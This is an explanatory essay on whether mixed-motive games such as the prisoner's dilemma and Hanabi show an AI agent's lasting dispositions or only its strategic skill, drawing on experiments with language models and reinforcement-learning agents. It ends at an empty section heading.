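# Do mixed-motive games reveal an AI agent's dispositions or only its strategic skill?

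## Games, payoffs and the difference between a disposition and a skill

Researchers often study the social behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) agents by having them play games. An experimenter sets the available moves and the points for each combination of moves, then records what the agents do. Many of these are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so an agent can gain by working with its partner or at its partner's expense. The results have some practical importance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) expects that an organisation's agents will increasingly deal with those of its customers and suppliers, and with some whose owners it does not know.

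Papers on experiments with mixed-motive games often describe the agents as cooperative, selfish or trusting. Researchers disagree about whether those words describe lasting traits. The same results might reflect only the agent's skill at the game, its instructions, or the wording of the test.

### One move in the prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If a language model answers "cooperate", the record of the game looks the same under five different explanations. The model may have given weight to the partner's points as well as its own. It may have expected the partner to repay the favour in a later round. It may have been following a prompt that told it to play fair. It may have answered out of a habit left over from training, without weighing the points.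 Or it may have misread the rules and thought that cooperating would earn it the most points.

To see why the move needs explaining at all, one needs the numbers. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for language models, use these payoffs, with player A's points first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

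If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns A one more point whatever B does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating and call cooperating the dominated action. B faces the same payoffs. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the partner's by two.

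Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. A player who switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would drop from 1 point to 0.

All this holds for a game played once, but repetition can change the best play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on Flood and Dresher's draft that this did not make defection irrational in a single game. He also distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games in which another round is always possible.

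The difference is easy to work out with the payoffs above. Suppose that each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the figure Tewolde and colleagues use, so the game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose also that B cooperates until A defects, then defects in every later round. If A always cooperates, it can expect 2 points in each of five rounds, or 10 in total. If A defects from the start, it gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four expected later rounds, or 7 in total. A player who cares only about its own points should therefore cooperate here, and the same is true whenever the chance of another round is above one half. At exactly one half, the two plans give the same expected total. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so repetition makes cooperation reasonable but doesn't guarantee it.

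The argument fails when the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten of ten, so a self-interested player defects there. If both players foresee this, cooperating in round nine brings no later benefit, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People tend not to follow it all the way back to the first round, and neither do many language models.

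Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games that included ten-round social dilemmas, and told them the number of rounds in advance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so 56.9% of the time in the last. Both models would have seemed cooperative from the opening rounds alone. Affonso reads the Claude result as cooperation valued for its own sake, but concedes that the model may not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. The percentages are rough because each of these two models played each fixed opponent only once per game, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

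### Shared scores and mixed motives

Whether a cooperative move is evidence of motive depends first on the game. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places games on a range from pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others', to pure conflict, as in chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Mixed-motive games occupy the wide middle of this range. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term, said that the mixture for each player is "the ambivalence of his relation to the other player", not something inside his own head (quoted in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020).

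The simplest kind of common-interest game is the common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same score. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses football to show how a small change in payoffs can turn such a game into a mixed-motive one. Members of a team all want the team to win, and each would willingly play their part in the best plan if they knew it. But if each player also earns a bonus for the goals they personally score, a striker may shoot when passing would serve the team better. The bonus still roughly aligns with the team's interest. In a social dilemma, individual and collective interests conflict, because each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. With more players, the usual examples are free-riding on a public good and overusing a common resource.

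The environments most common in AI research differ in whether the players' interests conflict. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help one another with a limited number of hints. In Overcooked, cooks share a cramped kitchen and must deliver dishes within a time limit. Both are common-payoff games in their standard form, and Dafoe and colleagues list them under pure common interest. A player who gives a good hint in Hanabi raises its own score by exactly as much as its partner's, so an observer cannot tell from the hint which score the player cared about.

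Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for groups of agents, consists mostly of mixed-motive games, with some purely cooperative ones. In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe on the eve of the First World War, and before each turn they negotiate agreements that they can't enforce. It is a less obvious example of a mixed-motive game because only one player can win outright, but Dafoe and colleagues observe that a third player typically gives at least two of the players a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. They class the politics of alliances as mixed-motive.

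### Payoffs, training rewards and stated goals

This research studies two quite different kinds of player. One is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which begins by acting more or less at random and, over many games, shifts towards whatever earns it more reward. Its builders usually train it for one game or a few similar ones. The other is a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text and from further training as an assistant. The experimenter describes the rules in a prompt, and the model replies with a move. It may never have earned a reward for playing that game.

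"What the agent was after" can refer to three things. The payoff is the number of points that the rules assign to a player. The training reward is the signal that shaped the agent's behaviour while it was learning. The stated goal is the goal given to a language model in its prompt. These may coincide in a given experiment, but much confusion comes from assuming that they always do.

McKee and colleagues pulled payoff and training reward apart on purpose. They used a game called Cleanup, in which five agents earn a point for each apple they pick. The apples stop growing if a nearby river becomes too dirty, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it, so each would rather that somebody else went. The researchers kept these rules fixed and changed what the agents learned from. An agent's reward was

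*U* = *r* − *w* · |*θ*\* − *θ*|

where *r* is its own points, *θ* is an angle that expresses how the points actually fell between it and the others, *θ*\* is the split it is built to prefer, and *w* sets how much a departure from that split costs it. A target of 0° means everything for oneself and 90° means everything for the others.

Groups trained with the selfish target ended with an average collective score of −9.9. Groups with the altruistic target averaged 563.8, though results varied widely between trained populations. A target of equal shares did little better than the selfish one, averaging 1.1. The researchers had set *w* at the value that worked best for altruistic groups, which may have favored that condition. The rules of the game and the learning method were the same throughout. One could fairly say that the altruistic groups had acquired a tendency to clean rivers, but it would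 be odd to call this a discovery about the agents' values, since the researchers had written the preference into the reward.

For language models, the stated goal serves partly the same purpose. The prompt that Tewolde and colleagues give their models includes the sentence "Your objective is to maximize your total points". In single games without any added mechanism for sustaining cooperation, the recent models they tested defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. A model that defects under that instruction is doing what it was told, so its defection is poor evidence of selfishness. The example prompt that Affonso prints gives the rules, the history of play and a question, but no goal. The model has to supply one, and it is unclear whether a model told "you are playing a game" should try to win, get along with its partner, or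 act as a helpful assistant would.

Game theory has a reason for not separating these things. As Tewolde and colleagues note, it usually assumes that payoffs capture everything a player cares about. On that assumption, a player who cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma has made a mistake. McKee and colleagues use a less restrictive model from social psychology, in which the rules set a "given matrix" of payoffs but each player acts on an "effective matrix", the outcomes as that player values them. A player who counted only the partner's points would find cooperation dominant in the table above. An experimenter can directly see only the given matrix.

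### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The dispute depends on a final distinction, between capabilities and dispositions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity, or disposition, as what it tends to do. A poker player, for example, may be excellent at bluffing and also scrupulous about repaying debts. In games, the most important capability is strategic competence, the ability to find and carry out the play that best serves a given goal. A disposition is a stable tendency to choose one kind of action over another as incentives vary. A single move is therefore at most one point in a pattern that covers many situations, and researchers can also describe that pattern formally.

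Skill and goodwill are easy to confuse because many skills can be used either to cooperate with a partner or to exploit it. An agent that predicts its partner well can use the prediction to keep an arrangement going or to pick the best moment to break it. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have done the second competently in its ten rounds, whatever the reason.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models do not necessarily cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight language models, each in a group of ten copies working together for twenty rounds. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible performance, while o3, the stronger model, reached 17%. Across the eight models, performance did not correlate significantly with general capability. However, eight models is a small sample, and the measure of capability was a rating based on people's votes between chatbot answers.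 A model can give answers people prefer and still lack the skill to coordinate with nine copies of itself, so o3's low score does not establish that it was unwilling to help.

A better comparison holds the skill fixed and changes the circumstances. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), which concerns civic disputes rather than games, defines capability as what a model can do when asked directly under benign conditions, and propensity as what it tends to do when the user applies pressure. A model may be able to write a fair summary of a neighbourhood quarrel and still help a determined user leave out the other side's case. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that accounting for propensities as well as capabilities improves predictions of how AI systems perform on tasks. This is a reason to measure both, but it does not establish whether games are a good way to measure them.

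An agent can also have a cooperative disposition without cooperating every time. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that few people would deploy an agent that anyone could exploit. An agent that stops cooperating with a persistent defector may be no less cooperative than one that continues. Prosociality is narrower than cooperation. It is a disposition to give something up to benefit others, beyond what self-interest or instructions explain. The player in the 80% example who cooperates to get 10 points instead of 7 has not shown prosociality.

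Researchers have interpreted the results of these games in three main ways. One view is that play across enough games and partners reveals stable tendencies, which differ between models much as preferences differ between people. Another is that play measures skill, so a good result shows how well an agent can pursue its goal but is little evidence of which goals it would choose. The third is that play mostly reflects wording and setting, because changing the story, the language or the size of the numbers can alter an agent's choices while the structure of the game stays the same.

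## The view that play reveals stable tendencies

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 received the same rules, payoffs and prompt in Affonso's dilemmas but behaved differently in the last round, so the cause presumably lies in the models. If the same difference keeps appearing when the opponents, payoffs and instructions change, the simplest description is that the two models have different tendencies. This argument doesn't assume that models have feelings or wishes.

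Researchers had already found such differences in much older models. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random, some more often than others. They also checked that the models understood the rules and could read the record of earlier rounds, so confusion is a less likely explanation. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and rarely retaliated if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated. Llama 2 and Llama 3 come from the same company, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

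### Choices that fit a preference

A difference in cooperation rates is not enough to establish a preference, for which economists have a stricter test. Under that test, someone who picks one outcome when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. If the person's preferences are stable, choices made at different prices should not contradict one another.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied this test to generosity. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, and varied how many points a token was worth to each. Two of their budgets, both of 60 tokens, illustrate the method. In the first, a token is worth 1 point if the student keeps it and 2 if the partner gets it. In the second, it is worth 2 points if the student keeps it and 1 if the partner gets it. The table shows four ways to divide the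 tokens, with the student's points first.

| Student | Giving is cheap | Giving is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the most for themselves | keeps 60: 60, 0 | keeps 60: 120, 0 |
| Wants equal points | keeps 40: 40, 40 | keeps 20: 40, 40 |
| Wants the largest total | keeps 0: 0, 120 | keeps 60: 120, 0 |
| Has no stable preference | keeps 50: 50, 20 | keeps 10: 20, 50 |

The last student gives little when each token passed is worth more to the partner and a lot when it is worth less. These choices are inconsistent for anyone who prefers more points for themselves when the partner's points are unchanged. In the first case, the student took 50 points and left the partner 20, written (50, 20), but could have kept 35 tokens and passed 25, for a result of (35, 50). Since (35, 50) gives the student more than (20, 50) and the partner the same, the student ranked (50, 20) above (20, 50). In the second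 case, the student chose (20, 50) over (80, 20), which is better than (50, 20) for the same reason. That choice ranks (20, 50) above (50, 20), which reverses the first ranking.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, named in the paper's title, extends this to longer chains of choices. If a person has chosen A over B and B over C, they must not choose C when they could have bought A and had tokens left over. Choices that never break this rule could all have come from a single well-behaved preference.

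Eighteen of the 176 students broke at least one of the consistency axioms, but only three did so by more than a trivial amount. Luck is unlikely to explain this consistency, because when Andreoni and Miller simulated people who divided the tokens at random, 78% of them broke the axioms on the eight budgets that most students faced. About 23% of the students were perfectly selfish, 14% always equalised the points, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more from it. Most of the others came close to one of these patterns.

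The preferences also had some predictive value. Andreoni and Miller used the token choices to predict that between 6% and 22% of moves would be cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. One of their earlier experiments had found 20%. Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected richer data on each person and again found that consistent preferences explained individual giving well and varied widely between people.

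This is roughly what a defender of the first view hopes to find in AI agents. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), consistency tests are useful for language models because they turn vague claims about alignment into claims that evidence can refute. But these tests don't measure kindness. A student who always keeps everything passes perfectly, and so would a one-line program that did the same. To learn what a chooser cares about, one has to see how much it gives as the price of giving changes.

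### Differences that persist as conditions change

Most game experiments with language models use the looser test of whether the models keep differing in the same way as conditions change. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied how long the game was likely to last. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After each phase of a tournament, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The language models made almost 32,000 moves. Their prompts were identical and gave the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round.

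A player earned 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. With these payoffs, cooperating with an unforgiving opponent earns more than defecting only if another round is more likely than not. Cooperating could therefore earn more when each round had a 10% or 25% chance of being the last, but not when that chance was 75%.

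The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The last two columns show how often each cooperated immediately after the opponent exploited it.

| Chance that a round is the last | Gemini, all moves | GPT-4o mini, all moves | Gemini, after exploitation | GPT-4o mini, after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
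| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

In the longest games, the models' overall cooperation rates are almost the same, and they differ mainly in how they respond to bad treatment. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore describe each model by a "strategic fingerprint" of four probabilities: how often it cooperates after mutual cooperation, after being exploited, after exploiting the other player, and after mutual defection. OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in every tournament, including two that used an older pair of models.

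The word "fingerprint" suggests more constancy than the data show. The final tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after each move, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the classic strategies. Claude returned to cooperation 62.6% of the time after being exploited, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. GPT-4o mini was still more forgiving than Gemini, but its rate had tripled with the change in opponents. Each tournament also ran only once. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, so its rate there is based on 194 moves. Even so, a gap between 2% and 96% is too large to be noise. The mix of opponents can't explain much of it either, since most matches in that tournament ended after the first move.

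A tendency should also persist when the prompt changes. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, simulated a city of 225 residents, all run by the same model, in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. A resident's reward peaks at 1 when the neighbourhood is half full. It is 0.8 at 40% full but 0.9 at 60%, so residents of a thinly populated area can gain by moving to a slightly crowded one, even when this lowers the city's total reward. The prompt defined the personal and collective rewards and left the model to weigh them. Li and colleagues tested six models with three versions of the prompt. One presented the choice as an individual decision, another told the model to consider what other residents might do, and the third also asked it to consider how they would react to its moves.

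They sorted the models into two types. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were "Altruistic Optimizers", which reached the best possible total under every version of the prompt. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B were "Adaptive Egoists", which put themselves first by default but could become more altruistic when residents shared a message board. With the middle version of the prompt and no message board, 53.8% of Gemini's moves raised the city's total without raising Gemini's own reward. None of o3-mini's moves did this under any of the three prompts, with or without the board.

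In two of the logged decisions, residents faced similar trade-offs and made opposite choices. An o1-mini resident moved to gain 0.02 points even though the city lost 1.44, and wrote that it valued its personal satisfaction. A DeepSeek-R1 resident gave up 0.02 points so that the city would gain 1.40. The second decision fits the definition of prosociality, although the sacrifice was tiny and the prompt had drawn attention to the collective reward. It would be more informative to know how large a sacrifice DeepSeek-R1 would make.

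The sorting is less convincing for some of the egoists. In games without a message board, o1-mini's share of selfish moves fell from 14.5% to zero when the prompt asked for more strategic thought. Qwen made no selfish moves in those games, but between a third and nearly two thirds of its moves hurt both itself and the city, which looks more like incompetence than egoism. Some of the percentages may also be based on very few decisions. Gemini's 53.8%, for example, could be seven moves out of thirteen.

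Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, varied the payoffs, which is closer to what Andreoni and Miller did. They repeated an experiment in which more than 500 people at a games festival in Barcelona had played one-round games drawn from a set of 121. Each player always got 10 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, but the payoffs for cooperating or defecting alone changed from game to game. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperation was in each player's own interest. Three small open models played every game 20 times.

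Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates closely followed people's across the games, with a correlation of 0.89. Qwen2.5-7B's were closer to the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93. Mistral 7B matched neither well and cooperated most, at 72% on average, against 48% for people. The differences are partly of degree, since Qwen's correlation with people was still 0.79. But they are better evidence of a tendency than a single cooperation rate would be, because they show how each model responded as the payoff it gave up by cooperating changed.

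The result depended on a lot of preparation. When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its cooperation looked almost random. The human-like pattern appeared after they told the model to reason in steps and used Qwen to filter out answers with logical errors. They had also rewritten the instructions until the models gave plausible answers. A defender can say that these steps removed noise and exposed the real tendency, while a critic can say that Llama's tendency when answering carefully is only one of several it has.

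### Skill, default or imitation

Sceptics can accept all these differences and still deny that they reflect values, since they might, for example, reflect skill. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found that frontier models can play repeated rock-paper-scissors with more strategic depth than people do. That game leaves no room for generosity, so better results in it reflect only greater skill. Skill may also explain much of the difference between Gemini and GPT-4o mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their total score, and in the 75% tournament Gemini worked out that this meant defecting. In a sample of its explanations that mentioned the length of the game, it cooperated only once, after miscalculating the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance in one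 of its explanations and then cooperated to "foster trust".

Defenders can reply that an unskilled player should sometimes cooperate too much and sometimes too little, whereas GPT-4o mini erred towards cooperation. It also didn't cooperate blindly, since it usually retaliated when the classic strategies exploited it. This answers only part of the objection, because a player following a crude rule, such as "be nice until someone isn't", would make the same one-sided errors without caring about its partner's points.

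Such a rule would be a default, which defenders of this view may call a disposition. If a model keeps cooperating as the incentives change, that is useful to know whatever the reason. But defaults can be specific to a narrow range of settings. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested the same Qwen2.5-7B in a 100-round game. It cooperated in every round, both with a fixed partner and when told that its partner would keep changing. People's cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with changing ones. Gao and Raffo interpret the models' persistence as a strong default towards cooperation.

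Qwen appears to play as game theory predicts in one study and to cooperate unconditionally in another. Repetition can justify cooperating with a fixed partner, but not with a stranger who has no memory of earlier rounds. The answer format may explain more of the difference. Gao and Raffo required a single-letter answer, a format that had made Llama's choices nearly random in the festival games. They also always used the same letter for cooperation, so a model that tended to answer "B" would have appeared to cooperate every time. Cera Palatsi and colleagues assigned the letters at random.

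Models may also be imitating the human text they learned from. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found consistent differences between models in repeated dilemmas. They attribute the play to statistical patterns from training, combined with the incentives and context, rather than to genuine goals. Cera Palatsi and colleagues dispute the narrower claim that models recite known results. They had Llama play 320 games not in the original experiment, and its pattern of play extended smoothly to most of them. They also argue that models trained on similar text would not differ so much if they were only retrieving it.

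These replies make recitation unlikely, but a model can imitate people without reciting anything. Defenders can accept this, because people also acquire many of their habits from others, and we still consider those habits their own. Imitation would be a more serious objection if it made a model change character whenever a prompt resembled a different kind of text. There is some evidence that this happens. Huynh and colleagues found that the choice between English and Vietnamese sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions shifts cooperation in four other models.

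The most direct answer to the skill objection is to estimate preferences and mistakes together. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with three newer models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three social dilemmas of up to five rounds with partners whose rules they knew. In a simplified form, the method assumes that an agent values money as

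*V* = (1 − *α*) · own payoff + *α* · partner's payoff

and chooses an action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*β* · *V*(*a*)). Here *α* measures altruism and *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the action it values most. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random. The full version also allows for concern about inequality and the environment, short-sighted planning, and a habit of repeating the last move. A stingy move could thus reflect a low *α* or poor planning, and Abels and colleagues fitted all the numbers jointly to see which combination best explained hundreds of varied scenarios.

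Without any instructions about what to value, all three models had an *α* close to zero in all three games. They were consistently selfish, unlike Llama 2, which Fontana and colleagues found to be generous. But in separate choice tests, including token budgets of the kind Andreoni and Miller used, the same models had an *α* of about one half, which means that they counted the partner's payoff as much as their own. Trouble with planning ahead cannot explain the gap, because it persisted in the last round of the games, when there was nothing left to plan for.

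Abels and colleagues found that a model fitted to an agent's choices in one game could predict the agent's choices in another. Its predictions were usually at least as accurate as ones that assumed perfect play and used the agent's instructed priorities. However, the agents in that comparison had been told what to value, so the result mainly shows that instructed priorities carry over between games. The researchers also concede that their method cannot uniquely separate preferences from imperfect decisions. For the three models without such instructions, the evidence supports only the fairly narrow claim that they looked after their own payoff in these games and that this could not have been predicted from how they shared tokens.

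## The view that play measures skill: Hanabi and Overcooked

Abels and colleagues needed a statistical model to separate what an agent values from how well it plays. In a common-payoff game no such model would help, because an agent's concern for its partner makes no difference to its best move. If a move brings both players the same score *S*, the simplified formula for value becomes

*V* = (1 − *α*) · *S* + *α* · *S* = *S*

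and the altruism term *α* cancels out. A player who cares only about itself (*α* = 0) and one who cares only about its partner (*α* = 1) therefore rank every possible move in the same order. If they are equally skilled, they are also equally prone to mistakes. Only an unusual player would rank the moves differently, such as one that disliked its partner's points more than it liked its own, or one that had no interest in the score.

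Supporters of the view that play measures skill can accept that some agents are far better partners than others. In Hanabi and Overcooked, researchers have traced many of these differences to what an agent could infer about its partner, and sometimes to a single change in training. If behaviour that looks generous or stubborn can arise in games where generosity has no bearing on the best move, the same behaviour in a mixed-motive game is not, by itself, evidence of a motive.

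### What a hint conveys

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 to 5. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which players recover mainly by discarding. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. A perfect game scores 25.

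Players have too few tokens to describe every card in full, so they have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Alice sees that Bob holds a red 1, which would start the red stack. If she pointed out his 1s, he wouldn't know which to play, because he also holds a yellow 1 that is no longer useful. She tells him instead which card is red, though this leaves him without its number. But Bob can see that Carol holds a blue 1, which Alice could usefully have pointed out. He reasons that Alice had little reason to spend the token on his red card unless he could play it now, so he plays it. According to the paper, even beginners reason like this in their first game.

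In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) introduced a method for detecting whether a partner's choices convey more than the hints' literal content. They calculated the chance that each played card would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and compared it with the actual failure rate. For example, suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. Eight equally likely possibilities remain, and three of them fit a stack, so a literal reader would expect the card to fail 62.5% of the time. In 425 recorded games between people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicted. This gap indicates that the partners' choices carried extra information, but its size does not measure how much, and it does not prove that the players used it. Among pairs of simple rule-based agents, the gap was −0.6 points,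 mostly because they played cards that were certain to fit.

The same method shows how much a player's results can depend on the partner. In an older set of games, people played with one of three AI agents and took similar risks with each, judged by the literal content of the hints. Their plays failed 14.4% of the time with an agent that chose its hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34.4% of the time with one that did not. The higher failure rate is more likely due to less useful hints than to people being less willing to cooperate.

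### Conventions that only one team understands

Hanabi players can infer more from a hint than it literally states, but this works only if both players interpret hints in the same way. Most trained Hanabi agents learn by self-play, in which one agent controls every hand and gradually improves the shared score. This process doesn't require the agent's hints to make sense to anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", which a separately trained partner took to mean "play your second card".

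"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent practising with itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time. If it then plays with an agent that independently settled on one of the nine, they match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both agents can single out without having met, so it is the better choice with a stranger even though it is worth less.

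Zero-shot coordination means playing well with an unfamiliar partner, without practice or prior agreement. Hu and colleagues developed a method to improve it, called other-play, which randomly relabels the game for each player during training. In Hanabi, it shuffles the names of the colours so that a secret code based on red or blue no longer works. They tested other-play on SAD, a leading self-play method at the time, with and without extra training in predicting which cards were playable. The table gives average scores out of 25 in two-player games.

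| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four kinds of agent played almost equally well with themselves. Someone who saw only the cross-play games might have called the first kind uncooperative and the last kind excellent team players. Yet all four had learned from the same shared score. They differed in how far they could rely on a partner knowing their code. Bard and colleagues had found a similar collapse a year earlier, when some agents that scored above 20 with themselves scored close to zero with others. The drop looks somewhat larger in their figures than in later work because Bard and colleagues followed the published rules and gave a team zero if it lost all three lives.

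Other-play also improved scores with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The sample was small, but the self-play agent was a fairly strong baseline, since it averaged 20.99 with agents whose training differed from its own only in the random starting point.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) took the idea further. At its first level, an agent learns to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so it relies almost entirely on the literal meaning of hints. In three-player games, these agents scored 20.52 with themselves and 20.41 with separately trained partners, while other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. The off-belief agents scored about three points lower with familiar partners, but their scores barely dropped with unfamiliar ones. At higher levels, agents learn to read more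 into a partner's choices, and Fukushima and colleagues found that the agents' advantage over the literal prediction rose from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points. Designers can therefore partly control how much an agent infers from a hint.

### Language models in Hanabi

Language models can play Hanabi from a description of the rules, without practising for millions of games. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in teams of five. On a 100-point scale, average scores ranged from 3.47 for Llama 3.1 8B to 30.00 for DeepSeek-R1, equivalent to about 7.5 of the usual 25 points. Each player who gave a hint also had to explain it, each player who received one had to interpret it, and another model graded how well the two matched. Models with better grades tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.76. The grade measures understanding of a partner, which is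 a skill, although general ability may have raised both the grades and the game scores.

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 models on Hanabi in teams of two to five. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in the two-player games, but it had scored only 6 on an earlier benchmark. This gap probably doesn't mean that the model was more than twice as cooperative in the later study.

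The prompt had a large effect on scores. When Ramesh and colleagues gave models strategic advice and a list of what each card could still be, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9 points on average, but nearly all the models that did not reason at length before answering got worse. When models had to keep their own notes instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini lost about 3.7 points.

Training could also improve play without any obvious change of motive. The researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for choosing moves that another model had rated highly. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, or 156%. Its win rate in a group number-guessing game also rose, from 61% to 73%, as did its accuracy on questions about events in very long texts, from 37.2% to 43.6%. Better tracking of information would explain all three gains, but greater kindness to a partner would not, since the reading task had no partner.

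Mixed teams of language models did not collapse as the early self-play agents had. When Ramesh and colleagues added one Grok 3 Mini player to teams of o4-mini, the scores were between those of teams made up of only one of the models. But this involved only one pair of models, and newer models have had the same problem in much simpler games.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them a joint reward of 10, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, but the players have never agreed on what it means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which carries a penalty of 5 but guarantees a total of 5. If Bob guesses from a light whose meaning he doesn't know, they can expect him to be right half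 the time and to earn nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

The models were told that independently developed agents would play together and that they should aim for a high score in those games. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning was more natural than the other, but still used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant the dog. Both were trying to earn the 10 points, but they failed because each expected the other to share its convention.

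More capable models were not reliably better at this. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy, which GPT-5.2 often missed. Among later models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players a short statement of general coordination principles led the models to choose the safe option consistently. This is hard to see as a change in the models' dispositions, since the players' interests were identical before and after.

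### Sharing a kitchen

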